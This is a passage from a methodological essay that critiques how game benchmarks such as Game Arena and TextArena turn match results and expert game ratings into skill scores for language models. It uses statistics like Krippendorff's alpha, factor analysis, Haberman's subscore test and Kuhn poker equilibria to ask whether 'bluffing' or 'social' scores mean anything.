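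Overall alpha could be high even if raters agreed no better than chance on that question. Suppose two raters score ten games on six dimensions, using only 0 and 5. On five dimensions they agree completely, with as many 0s as 5s. On the sixth, each rater gives a 5 to half of the games, but they agree on only four of the ten. Alpha is −0.14 for the sixth dimension alone, which is slightly worse than chance. For all 60 pairs of scores it is 0.80, which counts as satisfactory.

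A high alpha also does not prove that the raters followed the definitions. Lines of Action has one of the highest alphas in the survey, yet its mean rating for belief is 1.00. It should be 0, because the game has no hidden information.

### From ratings of games to a profile of a model

Game Arena combines the experts' ratings of the games with the models' results. The calculation has four steps, and each removes some information.

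1. Bradley–Terry, a rating system much like Elo, gives each language model a rating in each game. This step uses only wins, draws and losses, so it removes all information about how a model won.

2. The formula turns rating differences into expected chances of winning, subtracts 0.5, and averages the result over all opponents. This removes any absolute standard. If every model became equally better at deceiving people, none of these margins would change.

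3. For each dimension, the formula multiplies a model's margin in each game by the experts' rating of that game and averages over the games the model played. The result no longer shows which games the points came from.

4. The formula rescales each dimension so that the lowest model gets 0 and the highest gets 1. This removes the size of the differences, because the two ends of the scale look the same whether the models are far apart or almost equal.

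If $\bar m_{i,g}$ is model *i*'s average margin in game *g*, $e_{g,d}$ the experts' mean rating of that game on dimension *d*, and $G_i$ the set of games the model played, the last two steps are

$$S_{i,d} = \frac{1}{|G_i|}\sum_{g \in G_i} \bar m_{i,g}\, e_{g,d}, \qquad \hat S_{i,d} = \frac{S_{i,d}-\min_k S_{k,d}}{\max_k S_{k,d}-\min_k S_{k,d}}.$$

A technical choice in the first step has a larger effect than one might expect. The fit includes a penalty that pulls all ratings towards zero, and it is so strong that the ratings in a game span only 0.6 to 9.9 points. On Game Arena's ordinary leaderboards they span 317 to 1,648. With such a strong penalty, the published formula reduces to approximately

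$$R_i \approx 144\,\frac{W_i - L_i}{N},$$

where $W_i$ and $L_i$ are the model's wins and losses and *N* is the number of matches that all models played in that game. (In Bargaining, the fit stopped at 43% of this.) If two models both win 60% of their matches and lose the rest, but one has played twice as many, it gets twice the rating. Models do play different numbers of matches, because Game Arena stops pairing two models once it is clear which is better. Plomecka and colleagues report that the order of the models within each game stays close to the leaderboard, with rank correlations of 0.93 to 0.98. But a weighted average also depends on the distances between models, and these partly reflect how often each one played.

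Plomecka and colleagues describe the profiles as relative summaries that depend on expert judgement and rescaling, "not absolute measurements of model capability". For example, the highest-ranked model, Gemini 4 Carbon, reaches the upper end of the spatial dimension even though it came last of 39 models in Dots and Boxes, which has the second-highest spatial rating of the ten games. Its good results in the other board games made up for this.

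### What the social score contains

The social dimension covers modelling opponents and partners, and explicitly includes bluffing, deception, cooperation and adaptation. A game should get the highest rating, 5, if success depends almost entirely on coordinating with another player or on manipulating one. A game of pure teamwork and a game of pure deceit could therefore both get a 5.

The Coin Game comes close to the first of these. Two teams of two collect coloured coins on separate boards. Each player has a preferred colour, and a team gains points for coins in either teammate's colour and loses points for the others. The teammates are two copies of the same language model and can't talk, so each has to infer the other's preferred colour from its moves. Deception is useless because a player's opponents can't see its moves and misleading its teammate would lose its own team points. The game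 still has a social rating of 4.00, almost the same as poker's 4.07.

Word Association, which resembles Codenames, is also a team game between copies. One copy gives a one-word clue, and the other guesses which words on the board it refers to. A misleading clue would hurt the team. Together, these two games account for 39% of the total social weight in the table, while poker and Bargaining, where misleading an opponent can directly benefit a player, account for 41%. The three highest-ranked models have no poker results, so Bargaining is the only one of those last two games that counts for them.

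The table below shows the effect on three invented models, each exactly average except in the games listed. Each score is the sum, over games, of the model's rating points multiplied by the experts' ratings, before averaging and rescaling.

| Model | Above average by | Belief | Social | Language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 point in poker and Bargaining | 9.07 | 8.21 | 1.94 |
| B | 1 point in the Coin Game and Word Association | 7.11 | 7.89 | 4.56 |
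| C | 4 points in each of the five open board games | 8.52 | 9.00 | 0.52 |

Model A might be a skilled bluffer. Model B is good at working with a copy of itself and may never have misled anyone, but its social score is almost as high as Model A's. Model C has the highest social score, all of it from games such as chess and checkers.

Model C is more plausible than it may seem because games with a wider spread of ratings count for more, as they do in TextArena's average. On the ordinary leaderboards, Bargaining has the narrowest spread of ratings and chess the widest. If the same is true of the ratings used for the profiles, chess can separate two models by up to about 6.6 points (0.67 × 9.9) on the social dimension, and Bargaining by only about 2.5 (4.14 × 0.6). Chess would then affect the social ranking more than a negotiation game does, even though the experts considered chess hardly social.

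The social score is also hard to tell apart from the belief score, as the two have a correlation of 0.92 across the ten games. Dark Hex is the clearest exception, with 3.25 for belief and 1.75 for social, and it has the lowest alpha in the survey. Without Dark Hex, the correlation rises to 0.96.

This overlap also affects the models' scores, because the belief and social scores are weighted sums of the same game results, with similar weights. Even if a model's results in one game were unrelated to its results in any other, and results in every game had the same spread, the two scores would have a correlation of 0.97 among models that played every game. The scores therefore can't be used as evidence that social reasoning is a separate skill. A model that estimated hidden cards very well without considering its opponent's state of mind would also get a high social score.

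An evaluator can't read the social score as deception skill. Game Arena could get closer to a deception score without playing another match, because Plomecka and colleagues note that they can recompute the profiles whenever the expert ratings change. The survey would need to ask about deception and cooperation separately. It would also help to ask a more concrete question, such as how much a player would lose by never misleading anyone. The Coin Game and Word Association would then presumably score close to 0 on deception. The published table should include an alpha for the deception column.

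### Agreement is not accuracy

Krippendorff distinguishes two properties of ratings. *Replicability* means that other raters with the same instructions would give similar ratings, and alpha measures this. *Accuracy*, the stronger property, means that the ratings match a trusted standard, but researchers can seldom test it because such standards are rare. Nobody has a correct value for how much social reasoning poker requires, so the Game Arena survey can only test replicability.

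If experts who work separately agree that a game hides information or rewards teamwork, they probably understand its rules the same way, and the rating doesn't depend on one person's opinion. High agreement would make the ratings a good basis for choosing a varied set of games, which is one of the purposes Plomecka and colleagues designed them for.

Agreement among experts can't show how a particular language model wins, because the raters scored the games, not how the models played them. In Game Arena, GPT-5.6 Sol won 118 of 200 poker matches against Claude Opus 5. In transcripts of 2,000 hands, it bet or raised less often than Claude Opus 5, in 29% of its actions compared with 50%. These figures don't show how many bets were bluffs, so even if fifteen experts agreed perfectly that poker rewards bluffing, it would still be unclear whether bluffing won these matches.

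### What happened when researchers listened to pupils

Educational researchers also find that what a task seems to require can differ from what people do to solve it. One way to address this is the *think-aloud* method, in which pupils say what they are thinking while they solve a problem. *Verbal Protocols in Math* (2016), for example, applies this method to an expert model with eleven skills for dividing fractions.

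Experts have listed different skills for fraction subtraction. The table for Tatsuoka's fraction subtraction test has eight, including separating the whole number from the fraction and borrowing from the whole number. Akbay, Terzi and colleagues (2018), in *Expert-Based Attribute Identification and Validation on Fraction Subtraction*, asked whether these were the right skills for sixth-graders in Turkey. They worked with four mathematics teachers and a specialist in mathematics education, who went through the research literature, the curriculum and about 400 textbook problems. The group ended up with six skills.

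Three of the six match Tatsuoka's: turning a whole number into a fraction, finding a common denominator and subtracting numerators. The experts merged Tatsuoka's two simplification skills into one and added the skill of turning an improper fraction, such as 34/5, into a mixed number. The main dispute was about borrowing. To solve $7\tfrac{3}{5} - \tfrac{4}{5}$, a pupil can borrow from the 7:

$$7\tfrac{3}{5} - \tfrac{4}{5} = 6\tfrac{8}{5} - \tfrac{4}{5} = 6\tfrac{4}{5}.$$

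She can also turn the mixed number into an improper fraction, without any borrowing:

$$7\tfrac{3}{5} - \tfrac{4}{5} = \tfrac{38}{5} - \tfrac{4}{5} = \tfrac{34}{5} = 6\tfrac{4}{5}.$$

Turkish textbooks mainly teach the second method, so the experts replaced three skills (separating the whole number and Tatsuoka's two borrowing skills) with one, converting a mixed number.

Akbay and colleagues then gave each of 20 problems to between 12 and 20 sixth-graders, who wrote down every step and explained their thinking. Their solutions supported the Turkish experts. Pupils converted the mixed numbers, and everyone who solved a problem correctly had used the skills the experts had listed for it. This is good evidence about borrowing, because borrowing and converting look different in written work. The perfect match with the listed skills is somewhat less convincing than it sounds, because the experts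 who had chosen the skills also coded the solutions and then met to compare their coding.

Both tables could be right, because the skills a problem requires depend on how the people taking the test learned to solve it. Pupils who learned to borrow need the skills in Tatsuoka's table, while pupils who learned to convert need those in the Turkish one. Two groups of experts could therefore produce different tables for the same problem even if the experts within each group agreed perfectly.

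The pupils' explanations didn't settle everything either. When 255 pupils took a 29-question test based on the six skills, DINA fitted most questions reasonably well. The four questions that required only simplification were a problem, because the average correlation between their results was only about 0.30 and three of them had very high slips. Akbay and colleagues suggest unclear questions, poor answer options or misconceptions as possible causes. Simplifying before the subtraction and simplifying the answer may also be separate skills after all, as Tatsuoka had assumed.

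The risk is greater for games than for fractions, because teachers know the methods they teach, while Game Arena's raters had no comparable knowledge of how each language model learned to play poker. They could check their rating by going through a few dozen hands that a model won and counting how often its opponent folded the better cards. If that rarely happened, the social rating of 4.07 would describe how people play poker, and multiplying the model's results by it would credit the model with a skill it hardly used.

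## What language models' results show about separate skills

The experts rated games, but match results come from the language models themselves. These results can show whether models that do well in one bluffing game also do better in others than their general strength would predict. If they don't, a bluffing score either just measures general strength or averages games that have little in common.

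General strength explains much of the variation in language models' results. *SKILLEVAL* (Arda, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) cites an analysis of about 5,000 language models in which a single dimension explained 79% of the variance across six benchmarks. A separate bluffing skill would have to show up in the remaining variance.

### Looking for a social skill in Game Arena

Researchers use *factor analysis* to explain the correlations between many results by a few hidden dimensions, called factors. With one factor, model *m*'s result in game *g*, measured in standard deviations from the average, is

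$$z_{m,g} = \lambda_g\,\theta_m + \varepsilon_{m,g}.$$

Here $\theta_m$ is the model's general strength, $\lambda_g$ is the game's *loading*, or how closely results in that game follow general strength, and $\varepsilon_{m,g}$ is everything else. If two games share only general strength, their correlation is the product of their loadings. Two bluffing games with loadings of 0.6 should then have a correlation of 0.36. If the observed correlation were 0.60, the games would also share something else, which might be bluffing skill.

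Plomecka and colleagues publish separate ratings for each game in Game Arena, so we can test this on real results. The experts rated poker, Bargaining and Word Association as highly social and chess as hardly social. The table below shows the rank correlations for the 26 models with ratings in all four games. A rank correlation compares only the order of the models, and a value of 1 means the order is identical.

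| | Bargaining | Word Association | Chess |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Poker** | 0.34 | 0.43 | 0.34 |
| **Bargaining** | | 0.63 | 0.53 |
| **Word Association** | | | 0.70 |

Models' results in the three social games correlate slightly less with each other (0.47 on average) than with their results in chess (0.52 on average). Leaving out poker allows a comparison of 37 models, and the pattern is similar. Word Association has a correlation of 0.79 with chess and 0.70 with Bargaining.

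A single factor is enough to explain the correlations in the table, with no need for a separate social skill. The loadings on this factor are 0.91 for Word Association, 0.75 for chess, 0.71 for Bargaining and 0.47 for poker. For each of the six pairs of games, multiplying the two loadings gives the correlation to within 0.02. For poker and Bargaining, for example, the product is 0.33 and the correlation is 0.34.

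However, this is a weak test. With 26 models, the 95% interval for a correlation of 0.34 runs from about −0.05 to 0.65, so the test could easily miss a modest social dimension. It would also miss one if social skill mattered most in the same games as general strength. The results therefore neither support nor rule out a common social skill.

Luck explains little of poker's low loading. The 95% intervals for most poker ratings are about 25 points wide, while the ratings of even the middle half of the models span 66 points. Something that matters less in the other games must separate good poker players from bad ones. That could be bluffing, calculating odds or knowing when to fold.

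Two models, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro, have a large effect on the poker correlations. They rank fourth and fifth of the 26 in chess but last and second-to-last in poker. Without them, the correlation between poker and chess rises from 0.34 to 0.60, while the correlation between poker and Bargaining only reaches 0.37. Removing models after seeing the results isn't a fair test, but it shows how fragile the correlations are.

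Comparing two models of equal overall strength doesn't reveal a clear social skill either. In Game Arena's first release, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol had almost the same overall rating. GPT-5.6 Sol won their matches in poker and Bargaining, but it also won in chess, which doesn't test social skill. Opus 5 won in the other open board games. Plomecka and colleagues report that Opus 5 used 1.7 to 2.9 times as many reasoning tokens per turn as GPT-5.6 Sol in the board games, while GPT-5.6 Sol used more than twice as many as Opus 5 in poker and Bargaining. The difference in their results may partly reflect how much reasoning each model used in each game, so a model with a low social score might score higher if it reasoned for longer in the social games.

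### Few models, and many of them related

The 26 models come from only four companies, and models from the same company tend to have similar strengths. All six Google models are among the top eight in chess, and all six Anthropic models are among the bottom nine. Google's models also rank higher on average in Word Association. Part of the 0.70 correlation between the two games therefore comes from differences between companies, which may be unrelated to the skills the games share.

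A correlation across companies doesn't have to hold within each one. The rank correlation between chess and Word Association is 0.94 for the six Google models and −0.31 for the six Anthropic models, though six models are too few for either figure to be reliable.

Including related models also reduces a sample's effective size. If company membership accounted for half of the variation in a score, 26 models from four companies would provide about as much information about the average score as seven unrelated models, according to the usual formula for clustered samples.

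Arda and colleagues searched data on 3,811 language models for pairs of skills that usually occurred together. They then repeated the search within each of five large model families, such as Llama and Qwen. When they compared two families at a time, only 9% to 31% of the links found in either family appeared in both. If bluffing and persuasion occur together in one model family, an evaluator shouldn't assume that they do in another.

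### Predicting hidden poker decisions

Adding a factor to a statistical model never makes it fit its own data worse, even if the factor is meaningless. A fairer test is *held-out prediction*, in which the researcher hides some of the results, fits the model to the rest, and checks how well it predicts the hidden ones.

*Evaluating LLMs as Poker Players*, a student study by Sattiraju at Stanford University, applies this test to PokerBench, a benchmark of 11,000 situations in no-limit Texas hold'em. Each situation comes with the action recommended by a *solver*, a program that calculates near-optimal play. Seven language models chose an action in every situation. The best, GPT-5 mini, matched the solver 59.9% of the time, and the worst, Qwen2.5-7B, 27.0%.

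Sattiraju first fitted statistical models with 1 to 15 factors, without specifying which situations belonged together. The one-factor model predicted the hidden answers best, by a wide margin. Sattiraju then imposed five Q-matrices, each assigning every situation to one category and giving each language model a separate ability for each category. One Q-matrix grouped situations by the stage of the hand (before or after the first shared cards), and another grouped them by the solver's action. Two grouped them by eight poker skills, including bluff betting, value betting and bluff catching. Fixed rules assigned the skills in one, and the language model Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite assigned them in the other. The fifth combined the solver's action with the skill assigned by the fixed rules.

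The table below shows the average log-likelihood per answer. The log-likelihood is the logarithm of the probability that the statistical model assigned to what happened. Values closer to zero are better.

| Model | Categories | Log-likelihood per hidden answer | Gain over one free factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| One free factor | 1 | −0.883 | |
| Stage of the hand | 2 | −0.791 | 0.092 |
| Skills assigned by Gemini | 8 | −0.606 | 0.278 |
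| Solver's action | 4 | −0.601 | 0.283 |
| Skills assigned by rules | 8 | −0.574 | 0.310 |
| Action and skill combined | 11 | −0.547 | 0.336 |

Every Q-matrix predicted the hidden answers better than the single factor did. Sattiraju concludes that one accuracy score hides real differences in how the models play. That seems right, but the single factor is a weak baseline, which makes the gains look larger than they are. Giving every answer a 50% chance of being right would score ln 0.5, or −0.693, much better than the single factor's −0.883. Using each language model's overall accuracy as the prediction for every situation would score about −0.67.

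The likely reason is that the single-factor model also estimates a difficulty and a loading for each of the 11,000 situations. With seven language models and a fifth of the answers hidden, it has only five or six answers per situation, so its predictions are overconfident. Adding more factors made this worse. The preference for one factor is therefore poor evidence that poker is a single skill. The best Q-matrix gains about 0.12 per answer over predictions from overall accuracy, and sorting situations by the stage of the hand is worse than not sorting them.

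Even a meaningless set of categories can improve the fit, because it adds ability parameters for each language model. To measure this effect, Sattiraju ran a *permutation test*, shuffling Gemini's skill labels among the situations 20 times while keeping the number of situations per skill the same. On a measure that penalises extra parameters, the shuffled labels improved the fit about half as much as the real ones, so about half of the improvement did not depend on which skill each situation was assigned. The real labels improved the fit more than any of the 20 shuffles, so they contain some information.

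In a stricter test, Sattiraju shuffled the rule-based labels only among situations with the same stage and solver action. The real labels again beat all 20 shuffles, but by a smaller margin. Most of the information was in the action itself. Using the four actions alone as labels gained 0.283, and splitting them further, for example into value bets and bluffs, added only 0.053.

### The weak player that scored best at calling

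Qwen2.5-7B had the lowest accuracy of the seven models and the lowest ability in situations where the solver folded, checked or bet. But when the solver called, it had the highest ability estimate of any model for any action, because it called indiscriminately and so matched the solver in those situations.

A bluffing score can mislead if it counts only how many of the solver's bluffs a model matches, because a model that bets every weak hand will match them all. Suppose the solver bets 100 weak hands and checks another 100. Model A bets 90 of the hands the solver bets and 85 of the hands it checks, while model B bets 70 and 20. Model A scores higher, 90% against 70%, although it barely distinguishes good bluffs from bad ones. An evaluator should always report how often a model bets the hands the solver checks, as well as how often it bets the hands the solver bets.

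Held-out prediction and shuffled labels don't protect against this mistake. If a model nearly always calls, knowing that the solver called makes the model's answer very easy to predict. This habit improves the results of both tests, so part of the gain from sorting by action may come from such habits.

PokerBench also has no live opponent, so a model can get a perfect score for bluff betting by matching the solver's bets, without influencing what anyone believes.

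### When a separate score is worth reporting

A skill score usually rests on fewer results than the overall score, so it contains more noise. In 2008 the statistician Shelby Haberman proposed a test of whether such a *subscore* is worth reporting. The evaluator imagines the true subscore, the average that a player would get over endlessly many similar tasks, and asks whether the observed subscore or the observed total predicts it better. The subscore passes if

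$$r_s > c^2\, r_x .$$

Here $r_s$ and $r_x$ are the reliabilities of the subscore and the total, meaning the share of each score's variance that isn't noise, and *c* is the correlation between the true subscore and the true total.

Suppose a bluffing score has a reliability of 0.70 and the total has a reliability of 0.95. If true bluffing and the true total correlate at 0.95, the right side is 0.95² × 0.95, or about 0.86. This is above 0.70, so the total is a better guide to true bluffing than the bluffing score is. If the correlation is 0.80, the right side is about 0.61, which is below 0.70, so the bluffing score is worth reporting.

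The same idea applies to the four games from Game Arena. If the one-factor explanation is right, an average of the three social games captures about 75% of the variance in the strength they share, and adding chess raises this to about 81%. A score that includes chess would then predict a model's results in another social game better than a separate social score would. However, general strength explains only about 22% of the variance in the poker rankings, so it is useful to report poker separately.

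Splitting a test into many skills makes the scores much noisier. Kuang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *From Scores to Skills*, tested 30 language models on 70 concepts from a Chinese accounting exam, with three questions per concept. The experts who tagged the questions agreed almost perfectly (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.94), but three questions are very few. A model with the same 63% chance of answering every question correctly would get all three right on about 17 or 18 concepts and all three wrong on three or four. These results would look like strengths and gaps even though they came from chance.

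Kuang and colleagues support their method with two concepts that it classified as not mastered by Claude 3.5. The model answered all six questions on these concepts wrong, and five auditors mostly agreed on which concepts the questions tested. This shows that the concept tags were sensible and that the method detected the wrong answers. However, Claude 3.5 answered 74% of all questions correctly, so even if its mistakes were spread at random, we would expect it to get all three questions wrong on about one concept. New questions on the same two concepts would have been a better check.

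The statistical comparison in that study has a similar weakness. The chosen method reproduced 94% of the answers, compared with 75% for the best alternative, but it was fitted to those same answers. A flexible method can do well on this measure even if it cannot predict new answers.

Haberman's test doesn't show how to label a subscore. Qwen2.5-7B's score for calling would probably pass, since it is based on many situations and differs greatly from the model's overall accuracy, but it reliably measures a bad habit rather than a skill.

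### A hundred skills and thousands of models

SkillEval, built by Arda and colleagues, covers 3,811 language models and 9,523 questions on mathematics, science, reasoning and following instructions, which is far more data than any game benchmark has. GPT-4o-mini listed the skills each question required, and a clustering program merged the 13,276 different descriptions into 100 skills. A neural network then estimated each model's level of each skill, using only the skills listed for each question.

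Three annotators with engineering degrees checked 780 question-skill pairs, and a majority accepted 83.6% of them, which is encouraging for machine-made tags. But they only judged whether the listed skills were needed, and didn't look for missing ones. In the simulations of wrong Q-matrices, missing skills did much more damage than unneeded ones when the statistical model was flexible.

The results also suggest that no single rule for combining skills fits every task. On one reasoning question, models with both listed skills succeeded 74% of the time, while those with only one succeeded 22% to 33% of the time, roughly as DINA's "and" rule predicts. On an instruction-following question, one of the two skills was enough for 97% success.

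Arda and colleagues trained SkillEval five times from different random starting points, and the skill scores from different runs had an average correlation of 0.96. For IRTNet, a system that learns its own unnamed dimensions, the correlation was about zero. This was partly because IRTNet can learn the same dimensions in a different order or mix them together, while SkillEval's fixed Q-matrix keeps each skill in its own column. Even after the best possible realignment, IRTNet's correlation was only 0.10 to 0.43, so the fixed columns explain only part of the difference. The Q-matrix also makes SkillEval estimate each skill from many questions, about 139 on average.

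A score must be stable to be useful, but a stable score can still be named after the wrong skill. TextArena's weighted average involves no chance, so it would be perfectly stable even if someone swapped the bluffing and persuasion tags.

Arda and colleagues also tested whether the skill scores measure anything beyond general strength. They correlated each skill score with accuracy on hidden questions tagged with that skill, after removing what overall accuracy could explain. The table below shows the average remaining correlation for the 41 skills with at least ten hidden questions. For the shuffled-tag comparison, they shuffled tags only within each benchmark.

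| Removed before the comparison | Real tags | Shuffled tags |
|---|---|---|
| Overall accuracy | 0.35 | 0.22 |
| Accuracy on each of the 5 benchmarks | 0.135 | −0.02 |
| Accuracy on each of 38 subtasks | 0.021 | not reported |

The first row shows that the profiles contain more than overall accuracy, but shuffled tags do well too, since some models are better at certain benchmarks. The second row is good evidence that the tags carry information even within a benchmark. The last row shows that once we know how well a model does on each subtask, its skill scores add almost no information. One likely reason is that the prompt for GPT-4o-mini included the name of the subtask, so the skills may largely repeat the existing categories.

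In a game benchmark, each subtask is a game. A bluffing score would fail this kind of test if it gave no information about a model beyond its results in poker, Liar's Dice and the other games tagged as bluffing. The score could still be a convenient summary of those results, but it wouldn't be evidence that a common skill produced them.

Skill profiles can nevertheless be useful. When SkillEval chose the most suitable language model for each hidden question, the chosen models answered 65.7% of the questions correctly. Always using the strongest model gave 61.6%, and choosing with a statistical model that gives each language model a single general ability gave 61.1%. The single-ability model was better than SkillEval at predicting hidden answers when it had other language models' answers to the same questions. Using one skill instead of a hundred may not explain this difference, because the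 single-ability model also learned a separate difficulty for every question, while SkillEval estimated difficulty from the text.

The most relevant test for games is whether a skill score carries over to a new kind of task. Arda and colleagues trained SkillEval without IFEval, a benchmark on following instructions, and MuSR, a set of long reasoning puzzles. On MuSR, SkillEval's choice of model was about as good as always using the strongest one. On IFEval, the chosen models answered 41.0% correctly, worse than a random choice (43.7%) and far worse than the strongest model (73.1%). Some IFEval skills had no training questions, but most IFEval questions involved only skills that had them. A game benchmark could run the same experiment by hiding all poker results and predicting them from the other bluffing games. If bluffing scores predicted the poker results no better than overall ratings did,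 there would be little reason to publish bluffing scores.

Researchers can also use results to correct the machine-made tags. In *Scalable Text-Embedding-informed Cognitive Diagnosis of Large Language Models*, Liu, Xu and Gu (2026) grouped 903 difficult mathematics problems into 28 skills by the similarity of their texts and solutions. They used this grouping as a draft Q-matrix and fitted DINA to the answers of 2,765 language models, changing an entry when the answers gave strong enough evidence against it.

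In simulations with 30 skills, 1,000 noisy tasks and 500 respondents, the method got 51% of skill profiles entirely right when it gave the draft moderate weight. Using 3,000 respondents raised this to only 61%, but doubling the number of tasks raised it to 92%. These conditions are optimistic for a game benchmark, since half of the simulated tasks required only one skill and TextArena has only about 70 games. A draft based on the rules of games would also tend to group games that sound alike, such as card games.

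### Separating illegal moves from defeats

Part of a model's apparent general strength in games is its ability to make legal moves. Suppose model A loses 30% of its matches by making an illegal move and wins 60% of the rest, while model B always plays legally and wins 42%. Both win 42% of their matches overall, but A is much better in the matches where it plays legally.

*A Statistical Framework for Game-Based AI Evaluation* analyzes TextArena data, modeling premature endings separately from completed matches. It estimates one small set of skills from both and produces a map that shows how reliable each model is separately from how well it plays.

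Results also depend on how the game software handles errors. In the *MINDGAMES* competition, the top three models in Colonel Blotto, a game about dividing troops between battlefields, didn't end any of their 446 matches with an illegal move. In Secret Mafia, every top model made at least one error in more than 99% of its matches, but the software silently corrected many of these errors. In the iterated prisoner's dilemma, where two players repeatedly choose whether to cooperate or betray each other, the software replaced every invalid move with cooperation. A model that often got the format wrong would therefore have looked more cooperative than it was. To distinguish errors from deliberate choices in such a game, an evaluator needs the original moves as well as the final result.

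The skills inferred from TextArena results can help to predict how well models solve mathematical problems. This makes them more useful as a measure of general ability, but it is also a reason to be cautious about labelling any one of them "bluffing" or "persuasion". Guertler and colleagues present TextArena's skill profiles as particularly relevant to social skills such as negotiation and deception. A deception score should predict success in other games that reward deception much better than it predicts mathematics results.

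## What players do when they win

Correlations between results can show that two games have something in common, but not what a player did to win either one. To learn that, researchers have to look at the play, such as the bets in poker and the statements and votes in Mafia. Tagging a game with bluffing means assuming that players who bluff well win it more often. We can check this with arithmetic for Kuhn poker, one of the simplest games that TextArena tags with bluffing.

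### When bluffing makes no difference

Kuhn poker uses only a jack, a queen and a king. Two players each put one chip into the pot and get one card, and the third card stays hidden. The first player can check (pass) or bet one more chip. If the first player checks, the second player can also check or bet. A player facing a bet must either fold, giving up the pot, or call by adding a chip. If nobody folds, the higher card wins. A bet with the jack is always a bluff, because it can only win if the opponent folds.

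In a *Nash equilibrium*, neither player can gain by changing only their own strategy. *AlphaExploitem* (2026) describes this game's equilibria, in which α can be any number from 0 to 1/3.

| Card | First player's opening move | First player, after checking and facing a bet | Second player, after a check | Second player, facing a bet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jack | bets with probability α | folds | bets with probability 1/3 | folds |
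| Queen | checks | calls with probability 1/3 + α | checks | calls with probability 1/3 |
| King | bets with probability 3α | calls | bets | calls |

The first player loses 1/18 of a chip per hand on average whatever α is, so she does equally well bluffing with a third of her jacks or with none of them. If she checks a jack, she loses one chip. If she bets it against a king, she loses two. If she bets it against a queen, she loses two chips a third of the time and wins one chip the rest of the time, which averages zero. The two cards are equally likely, so a bluff also loses one chip on average. Against this opponent, she could even bluff with every jack without losing more on average, so the limit of 1/3 matters only if the opponent adapts.

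The second player has a single equilibrium strategy, which includes bluffing with a third of his jacks after a check. If he never bluffs, he loses nothing until the first player notices. She can then fold every queen when he bets and bet every king herself, which turns her expected loss of 1/18 of a chip per hand into a gain of 1/18. Results vary by more than a chip from hand to hand, so it would take roughly 450 hands to distinguish this difference from luck.

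The most profitable bluffing rate therefore depends on the opponent. The first player should bet every jack if the second player calls with the queen less than a third of the time, and should never bluff if he calls more often. The winner of a tournament could be the player who bluffs most or the one who bluffs least, depending on who else entered. A low win rate over many hands can reveal bad mistakes, such as folding a king, but a high one doesn't show how often a player bluffs or whether the bluffs helped.

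*Skill Issue* (Cheng, Gaber and colleagues, 2026) found that a model's bluffing rate in TextArena can vary widely with little change in its results. Three small open models played against copies of themselves, with each side reading the game in one of eight languages. A match of Kuhn poker lasted three hands, and the player with the most chips won. Qwen bluffed with the jack more than twice as often in some languages as in others, but its average winning margin (the share of matches won minus the share lost) differed by only 0.13 between its best and worst languages. In Nim, a game about removing objects from piles, the difference was 0.85.

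Gemma, another of the three models, almost never bluffed but bet at least 92% of its kings. In equilibrium, a first player who never bluffs never bets a king either. An opponent who noticed Gemma's habit could safely fold a queen to every bet. The win rate is unlikely to reveal this weakness in matches between copies of the same model, because both sides share it.

### Is a calculated bluff deception?

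*How Far Are LLMs from Professional Poker Players?* (2026) describes equilibrium play in Kuhn poker as "balancing deception and value extraction". This description has some merit. If the second player holds the queen, he should think the first player equally likely to have the jack or the king before she acts. After she bets, the chance that she has the king rises to 3/4, because she bets kings three times as often as jacks. If she has the jack, her bet has moved his belief away from the truth, and she profits if he folds.

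However, he knows that a quarter of such bets are bluffs. Like the opponent in the earlier example of pot-sized bets, he is right about how she plays, so this is at most a borderline case of deception.

*Quadratic Programming Approach for Nash Equilibrium Computation in Multiplayer Imperfect-Information Games* (2025) describes equilibria of a three-player version that include bluffing and *slow-playing* (checking a strong hand to invite a bet). A program can find such strategies by solving equations, and a player can follow them without considering what her opponents believe.

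Slow-playing shows why a count of bluffs can mislead. At α = 0, the first player never bluffs, so she would appear perfectly honest by that count, but she hides every king by checking it. At α = 1/3, she bluffs as often as the equilibrium allows and bets every king openly.

### 900,000 hands without a word

Full poker leaves far more room for skill. *Game Arena* (Doerschuk-Tiberi, Yan and colleagues, September 2026) reports on 900,000 hands of two-player Texas hold'em played by ten of the strongest models available in February 2026. Each pair of models played 20,000 hands, and every sequence of cards was dealt twice with the seats swapped, which removes much of the luck.

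The models couldn't talk to each other, so they could mislead only through their bets. Their instructions were to play close to the theoretical optimum and depart from it only to exploit an opponent's habits. Both players' cards were revealed after every hand, and each model saw the history of up to 100 hands, so a player who bluffed too often would soon be found out. These rules make the game a good test of mixing bets and adapting to an opponent, but they make a false impression hard to maintain for long.

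The table shows each model's winnings in big blinds. A big blind is the larger of the two forced bets that start a hand. The other columns describe play before any shared cards appear.

| Model | Big blinds won per 100 hands | Raised when first to act | Folded to such a raise | Re-raised it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 46.6 | 92% | 8% | 35% |
| o3 | 29.7 | 87% | 22% | 34% |
| Grok 4 | 27.1 | 95% | 13% | 57% |
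| Claude Opus 4.5 | 17.6 | 88% | 23% | 12% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 12.8 | 89% | 14% | 16% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 5.5 | 72% | 34% | 16% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | −10.1 | 79% | 24% | 29% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | −15.2 | 53% | 44% | 6% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | −19.2 | 84% | 23% | 31% |
| GPT-5 mini | −94.9 | 98% | 21% | 18% |

A model that raises with over 90% of its hands must be raising with many weak ones. The best player, GPT-5.2, and the worst, GPT-5 mini, both did this. GPT-5 mini raised more often and lost 94.9 big blinds per 100 hands, more than the 75 it would have lost by folding every hand. Across all ten models, the rank correlation between opening raises and winnings is 0.26, but without GPT-5 mini it is 0.73. Raising with weak cards therefore seems to help models that play the rest of the hand competently.

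Winnings also depended on the opponent. Grok 4 came third overall but had a winning record against only three of its nine opponents. It won 90% of its matches against GPT-5 mini, and large wins like this made up for its defeats against other opponents.

None of these figures measures bluffing. A player who opens with a raise on a weak hand may win later because better cards arrive, and the decisive bluffs usually come at the end of a hand, when no more cards can help. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues suggest that play after the opening round may explain much of the difference between models. They have published the full record of every hand, including both players' cards, so other researchers could count how often an opponent folded the better cards, as proposed earlier. GPT-5.2's winnings show that it plays poker well, but until someone does that count, bluffing is only one of several possible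 reasons.

### A Werewolf rating for each role

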